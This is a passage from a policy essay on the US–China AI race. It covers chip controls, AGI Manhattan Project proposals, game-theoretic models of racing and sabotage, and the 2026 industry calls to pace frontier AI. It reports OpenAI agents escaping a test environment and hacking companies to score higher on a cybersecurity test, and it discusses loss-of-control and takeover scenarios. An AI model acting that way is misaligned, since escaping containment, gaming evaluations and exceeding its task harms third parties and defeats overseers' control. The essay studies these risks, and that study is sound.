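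The two proposals fit together, because a company can slow down with less fear if rivals that don't slow down are short of chips. But events since 2022 give this argument only limited support. American models were some months ahead for most of that time, and American companies mostly used the lead to build faster. The clearest exception came after Amodei's essay, when he promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models, and OpenAI and other American companies pledged similar measures.

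One reason for the weak record is that American companies are also racing each other. Withholding chips from DeepSeek does not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Chip controls can make it safer for the United States to slow down, but its companies also need an agreement among themselves or a common rule to do so.

The controls might also increase hostility, which could cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead. "Racing to the precipice" models the leader's level of safety as its lead divided by the follower's enmity, or how much the follower minds losing. As an invented example, suppose full precautions take two years, the United States leads by eight months, and China's enmity is 0.5. The United States would then take two thirds of the precautions. If new controls extended its lead to 11 months but raised China's enmity to 0.7, it would take about 65% of them, slightly less than before.

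### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the most prominent critic of the controls. He argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helped their Chinese competitors by leaving them the market. Chinese customers have moved towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers since 2022, and those sales help pay for the development of better chips.

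The H200 episode complicates this argument. When the United States allowed China to buy the H200, which was better than Chinese chips, Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. If American restrictions had been the main reason China bought domestic chips, that permission should have slowed the shift. Supporters of the controls can say that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, since its first chip fund is eight years older than the 2022 rule. Critics can reply that Beijing had learned from four years of restrictions not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off again.

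The controls probably sped up China's existing policy of developing its own chips. Washington can't easily undo this by allowing sales again, because Beijing has no guarantee that the next administration will keep allowing them. But Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and collect H200s in Hong Kong because domestic chips don't meet all their needs. For now, the controls appear to be making Chinese AI more expensive while also helping to create a domestic chip industry that will make the controls less effective.

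### How the controls look from Beijing

To Washington, refusing to sell chips to China looks defensive, and the military concern has some basis. According to The Straits Times, at least seven university labs that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. But the same chips can be used to plan an airstrike or run a shopping site, so controls that weaken the Chinese military also hold back the Chinese economy.

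Beijing therefore has reason to see the controls as an attempt to keep it behind. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead supports that reading, as does the 2022 announcement, in which a senior official mentioned China's surveillance, its military modernisation and its ambition to lead the world in AI.

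Chinese restrictions create the same problem in reverse. Zhou Mi, a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), defends the metal controls as a way to safeguard national security. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of stretching the same concept to justify abuse. Each government sees its own controls as protection and the other's as coercion, which is a security dilemma in trade.

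Washington could make its controls look more defensive by exempting uses that don't threaten the United States, as the November rule does for systems that recommend products or videos. Saying what China could do to have the controls relaxed would also help, but Washington can't do that while it aims for the largest possible lead.

### Whether chips could pay for restraint

The 2025 suspensions show that the two governments can each suspend an export control in exchange for the other doing the same. China also reacted cautiously to the November 2026 rule. It threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended its suspension of the metals ban until 27 January 2027. The previous suspension had lasted a year, but this extension lasts only two months, so the ban could soon return.

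Trading chips for restraint in AI would be harder. China could break a promise to hold back the day after the chips arrived, and the United States could not take them back. The United States would therefore want to see restraint before it shipped anything, while China would want the chips first.

Rented computing suits such a bargain better, because the United States could approve it for a few months at a time and withdraw approval if China cheated. Each renewal would reward another round of restraint in the repeated game. The licences would have to limit Chinese customers to running existing services, since otherwise the reward for restraint would help China build more powerful AI. China might also refuse to let its companies depend on computers that the United States could switch off.

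The offer is likely to lose value as Chinese chips improve. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests that older chips already have little bargaining value, though access to newer ones might interest it more. China would also have to trust the United States to keep selling. Democrats in the Congress that takes office in January are signalling that they will push for stricter controls, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so they could try to undo any deal Trump made.

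## Proposals for a national project to build AGI first

The United States uses chip controls to hold China back, and some Americans also want their government to start a national project to build AGI. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made this its top recommendation. Berg and Ho, in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, quote its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They estimate that such a project could bring forward the growth of computing power for AI by two years.

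Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the fullest case for a national AGI project that June in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He also launched an investment fund for AGI at the time, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he had a financial interest in the subject. But his reasoning is easier to check than that of most advocates of a race because he spelled it out in more detail.

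### From fast progress to a safe lead

Aschenbrenner considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later. Superintelligent systems would then work on weapons, and armed forces might make a century of technical progress in less than ten years.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in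 superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage.

Leopold Aschenbrenner did not think China was racing for AGI in 2024, but he expected it to start once its leaders saw what was at stake. He argued that China could already make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States, and could steal whatever else it needed. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened security.

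Finally, Aschenbrenner expected that someone would have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure the new systems were under control. A country could do this and stay ahead if its lead was two years, but not if it was two months. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would. He concluded that the United States had to get well ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and use the rest to impose safety rules on everyone else.

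Each step depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about 33%. Aschenbrenner could reply that a one-in-three chance of losing to a dictatorship is more than enough reason to act.

The American lead may also be too short for the safety step. Epoch AI's estimate in the previous section put Chinese models about seven months behind on average. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of that, and Aschenbrenner says a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. He hoped for a longer lead, and thought that if American labs kept their algorithms secret, their advantage might equal a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. By the rough formula in the previous section, that is a lead of about 11 or 22 months. But the labs would have had to become far more secure. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's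 Receipts*, an assessment on a personal website, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected, while his predictions about computing and energy have been more accurate.

The plan also needs an American government that wants to use its lead to proceed cautiously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. A lead would let the government slow down, but Aschenbrenner proposes no mechanism to make it do so.

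### What the Allies knew about a German bomb

Aschenbrenner himself compares AGI to the atomic bomb. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the essay, he recalls that people mocked the physicist Leo Szilard when he first urged his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret. As experiments convinced more scientists that a bomb was possible, the government stepped in. Aschenbrenner expected the same to happen with AGI.

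The fear of a German bomb that drove the Manhattan Project was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and many of the physicists who warned about a German bomb were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were. In 1942, the US Army took over the American effort, while the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany's programme shrank to research on reactors. By early 1944 British intelligence saw no sign of a large German effort, but the Allies had no firm evidence that the programme was small until November, when an American mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

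Work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the laboratory at Los Alamos around the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By 1945 the government had spent nearly $2 billion. Germany surrendered in May, about ten weeks before the first test, and the United States dropped both its bombs on Japan in August.

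As with the missile gap, better information about the rival came too late to stop the build-up. By then the project had other purposes and a large staff. Evidence that China was not trying to build AGI might have just as little effect on an American AGI project, especially since AGI would also be worth a lot of money.

The nuclear analogy gives less support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a leading power can impose safety rules. As proof, he points to the United States' offer to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. But in 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, the Soviet Union refused its proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had the bomb and both superpowers wanted to stop others from getting it.

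The American nuclear monopoly also did not allow Washington to dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and tested its own bomb in August 1949 with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner can reply that the early American arsenal was small and that superintelligence would be far more powerful. That may be true, but then the nuclear monopoly is not an example of the decisive advantage he predicts.

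### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race even if superintelligence would be decisive. They assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower all others, and that governments understand this and care above all about their survival. They argue that these beliefs, which make a race seem necessary, also make it disastrous.

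If Beijing holds these beliefs, an American project threatens China's survival. Beijing then has reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, even at some risk of nuclear war. It might begin with cyberattacks or a limited strike and hope that Washington would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

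- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely with so many buildings, power lines and researchers involved.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

China could steal American research instead of attacking, but that would erase the American lead. Better security would protect the lead but leave China with fewer options short of force.

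The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that can defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up, and that speed would also leave its developers little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Merging the American labs into one project would end the contest among them, which contributed much of the danger in Gan's model, but it would concentrate that power further.

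Katzke and Futerman illustrate how a government might still decide to race. Suppose the US government believes there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Racing then looks safer. The example leaves out war. If the American project also had more than about an 11% chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

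Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and would not fit the text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is even 11% sure that its rival will, compared with 75% in the first section's example. Very imperfect inspections would be enough because Katzke and Futerman assume that racing is worth little whatever the rival does.

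This argument works best against people who are certain that superintelligence would be decisive. If both governments put the chance at only 20%, that might justify a project that also produces profitable software, but it would hardly justify bombing a nuclear power's data centres. Racing would then be less likely to provoke an attack. The danger of losing control would remain, but in this milder case development might also be slow enough for safety researchers to keep up.

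Whether governments would attack is uncertain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly attacked, but the players, unlike governments, were not risking real cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race, and says a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless is hard to imagine. It adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of runaway AI progress could produce a similar crisis. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

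### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They, too, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes their fear that officials in a race would accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind.

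"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its alternative to a national AGI project mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that a state expecting this would have little reason to try, and that deterrence would require neither a treaty nor trust between rivals.

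The first section's table can be used to estimate roughly how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter racing. A country that races against a restrained rival gets 8 points, and it gets 6 if both show restraint. If successful sabotage left the racer with nothing, racing would score worse on average than mutual restraint once sabotage had more than a 25% chance of success. The threat can therefore deter racing even if sabotage usually fails, provided that the saboteurs can detect the project in time and their attack does not lead to war.

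Critics doubt that governments can count on any of this. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made that case in their 2025 response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, looked for changes that would let the proposal meet the usual conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is deciding when to act, because a bid for superintelligence is harder to recognise than a missile launch and could look much like the next commercial model. American companies are building huge data centres anyway, so China could not treat each new one as a reason to attack.

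Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it. Norwegian commandos blew up the heavy-water equipment that supplied Germany's nuclear researchers in February 1943, but the plant was running again within months. The Allies had to bomb it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as China and the United States do.

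Sabotage would get harder each year. If better algorithms continue to cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, a project would need only 1/27 as much after three years. Far more buildings could then house it, which would make it harder for a saboteur to find.

In a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the strategist Karl Mueller considers how a country could protect its AGI project. It can hide or harden its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival. Threats of retaliation are weak against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame. Protecting the facilities undermines deterrence by sabotage, which requires both countries to leave their data centres vulnerable even though any company would rather protect its own against criminals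 and spies.

### The "suicide region"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect fear of a rival's response to stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, David Tan of Macquarie University in Australia describes a race that fear of catastrophe cannot stop. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The payoffs are

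leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a state in it deploys AGI even though it expects a net loss.

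The table shows an example in which AGI is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of success is 80% and the winner takes everything.

| | *D* = 500 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −30 | −130 |
| Follower's payoff | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 |
| Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deployment has a positive expected value if AGI is worth more than | 137.5 | 262.5 |

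Doubling the harm from a catastrophe makes both states much worse off and widens the suicide region, but leaves the advantage of leading at 70. Tan concludes that warnings about extinction will not slow the race, and that even a serious accident short of extinction will slow it only if governments respond by changing the payoffs.

As Tan says, this result assumes that the two states are already racing. If both could wait, and each got 0 for waiting, neither would want to deploy alone and get −30.

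The example then becomes a coordination game. Suppose that if both states race, each bears the cost and has an even chance of leading, for an expected payoff of −70. When *D* is 500, a state should wait if it is at least 50% sure that its rival will. When *D* is 1,000, it needs to be only about 19% sure. A worse catastrophe now makes restraint easier, and a frightening accident could help. Tan's model and RAND's therefore disagree mainly about whether the two governments can still choose to stop together.

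Two other assumptions affect the pressure to race: that the winner takes nearly everything, and that AGI is equally likely to be safe whichever state deploys it. In an extension, Tan drops the second assumption and lets each state believe that its own AGI would be safer. If a state in the example gives its rival only a 70% chance of success, it expects −150 from following, and the advantage of leading over following rises from 70 to 120. Doubling *D* would raise that advantage to 170. This creates what Tan calls the saviour's trap, in which people who fear a catastrophe and trust only themselves to avoid it have the strongest reason to hurry.

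Sharing AGI's value between the leader and the follower would weaken the pressure to deploy early. In the example with *D* at 500, the follower would need about 48% of that value before competition stopped pushing states to deploy earlier than would be best for both together. Tan also proposes that developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed a system without safety certification. To remove the pressure completely, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, or ten times the value of AGI in this example, so Tan treats the figure as a direction rather than a practical target. For the United States and China, either scheme would need an agreement that both expected to hold after one of them pulled ahead.

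### Whether faster development could steady relations

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the Perry World House collection that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, as long as each side could follow the other's progress.

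Kreps also expects AGI to help. She imagines governments using it to simulate a crisis and forecast, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade or how sanctions would affect both economies. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might misread each other less often.

Kreps's argument gives little support to a Manhattan Project for AGI. She assumes that governments can see published test results and estimate how much computing power their rivals use, but such a project would hide this information. She also admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.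 He sees speed itself as the danger, since competing companies have already cut the time they spend on testing. If he is right about the timing, the murky period Kreps describes will be short whether or not anyone accelerates development.

More information would not remove every reason to fight. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that a state may go to war even when it fully knows its rival's strength, if it expects to become much weaker and cannot trust the rival to hold back later. A government that could watch its rival approach a decisive advantage would be in that position. Tan similarly finds that monitoring calms the race while both sides are far from AGI but can set off a final sprint when one of them gets close. Kreps's argument therefore holds up best if AGI does not bring a decisive advantage.

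### How decisive a lead would be

In his contribution to the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that not even AGI could guarantee a first strike that destroyed all of a major power's nuclear weapons. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. A country with a huge economic and military lead still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

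In their 2025 paper against racing, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat espionage as a reason to expect less from winning. They think a lead could be short-lived because a rival that steals the winner's system does not have to repeat the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, adds that better algorithms will probably let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A winner would then have to use its advantage quickly to stop others from catching up, perhaps by force. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft, but treats it as a reason to lock down the labs.

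None of them can test these claims. Fearon reasons from what defenders can do against weapons people already understand, and a superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares human speculation about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But the comparison doesn't help Aschenbrenner much, since it implies that a country couldn't foresee what a superintelligence would do to the country's enemies or to its own makers.

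What leaders believe may matter more than who is right. Mueller points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a war even if such a strike were impossible. If Washington and Beijing both overestimate the advantage of building AGI first, they will run the risks of a race without the winner gaining what it expected.

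## The 2026 call to slow down and the answers from Washington and Beijing

Governments depend on companies to build the systems they are racing for, and some have tried to hold back. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down together, and several of his main rivals agreed. Trump did not agree, and a Chinese state newspaper called the idea an attempt to hold China back.

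### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

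The May 2025 version still required a pause in training if security was inadequate, but it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said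 this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

What remains of the promise to delay depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
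| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The first row resembles the behavior of the leader in "Racing to the precipice", who takes as many precautions as its lead allows. The second is an offer to hold back if everyone else does. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a company would break that promise as soon as the others kept theirs. So if Anthropic means the offer, it either sees the situation as a coordination game or expects to face the same rivals again. But the offer's condition is hard to meet. If there were five rivals and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time.

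Competition only partly explained the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. These results were weak grounds for asking anyone else to stop. Washington had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. RAND had also judged that the strictest security standard, meant to keep out the most capable state hackers, was not yet possible and would probably require government help. An agreement between the companies would not make biology tests more informative or protect the companies from foreign intelligence services.

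Anthropic's experience with cheaper safeguards was better. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 protections on its own, at what it called a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy within months of its release, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits such policies with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. So one company's example can spread among competitors, at least while it costs little to follow.

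The claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is disputable. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still lowers the risk of catastrophe. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic believes it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, but if every developer believes the same about itself, they fall into the saviour's trap that Tan describes, and none of them pauses.

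The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, and had revised it three more times by 26 May. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite on its own, which matters for any later attempt to slow down together.

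### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gave the first count of signatures, which passed 1,200 by the next day. The signatories thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure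 not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, or deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is technically possible.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This made the letter easier to sign. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies and that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

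Early on, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a rough count that took employee numbers from LinkedIn. Many of those who didn't sign may never have been asked. Senior researchers were overrepresented among the signatories. The letter is therefore good evidence that people who know the technology well are worried about how fast it is advancing, but weaker evidence of what their companies would give up to slow it down.

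Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slowed down alone risked defeat. Slowing down alone is also a losing move in a coordination game, where each side prefers to slow down if the others do. The companies need penalties only if a company such as OpenAI would speed up once it had proof that Anthropic, Google and the Chinese labs had slowed down.

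The signatories mostly asked for verification. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination", and thought that more domestic openness alone would not solve an international race. His colleague Dean Ball suggested that coordination could start with just the United States and China. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, noted that competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, so an agreement to release better products more slowly could look like a cartel.

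Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

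### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had previously hoped that companies could compete on safety while moving fast, which he called a race to the top, but he now thought that safety work could not keep up.

He gave two reasons, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress faster still. And OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved this way could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not want companies to stop training models.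 His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
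3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

The evaluators are meant to make the second step work, since a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to break its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which supports this reasoning. But evaluators inside American companies would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them, and Washington would learn nothing from them about Chinese labs.

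The order of the steps creates a timing problem. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so if American companies alone delayed by a year, Chinese models would reach those capabilities first.

Amodei wanted to lengthen the lead through tighter limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. The rough formula from the section on chip controls suggests that China would have to lose about two thirds of its computing power to go from seven months behind to a year behind, and about 97% to fall two years behind. The controls are unlikely to achieve that. A slowdown might itself help a little, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. Even so,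 a delay as long as Amodei wants probably requires China's participation, which he left until last.

### How the companies answered

The technology writer Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing for weeks the need to pace frontier development, and promised to let independent evaluators into his company too.

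Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In effect he denied that there was a trap, since a company that holds back a dangerous model for its own reasons does not need an agreement. Relying on those reasons works for dangers that would hurt the company itself, such as a model that embarrasses it or attacks its customers, but less well for a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

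Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already rejected Amodei's warnings in June 2025. Fortune reported that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and accused him of believing that the technology was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this. Huang also had a commercial reason to object, because Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race and would lose sales in a slowdown.

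Critics outside the chip industry have made the same accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes companies towards the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the companies police themselves and to entrusting so much power to Amodei.

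A slowdown can protect a leader. If nobody may advance faster than an agreed rate, a company that is ahead stays ahead and has time to sell what it has already built. Meta, which was further behind, opposed the idea, as expected if this explanation is right. But a limit on only the most advanced models would have the opposite effect, because everyone behind the leaders could keep catching up. Musk's company was also behind Anthropic, yet he supported the proposal. His support is hard to interpret, since he gave up nothing by agreeing as long as the government refused to act.

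Even if the accusation of self-interest were true, it would not make a slowdown a bad idea. The naval limits of 1922 kept the United States and Britain ahead of Japan and still stopped a battleship race. The accusation does affect who should write the rules and check that companies follow them. Amodei (2026) partly conceded this in November by turning to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

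Mowshowitz had a different complaint about the second essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety, and that this encourages rivals to copy both the racing and the safety practices. He thinks the example doesn't justify the extra speed if it falls short of what safety requires. He notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

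### How the governments answered

Trump answered Amodei within a day with the slogan "whoever wins AI wins". Altman had been telling White House officials about the need to slow down since at least July. After Trump's refusal, Altman tried another approach, which Romero jokingly paraphrases as telling the president that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was trying to change Trump's personal payoffs, since the payoffs to the country had not persuaded him.

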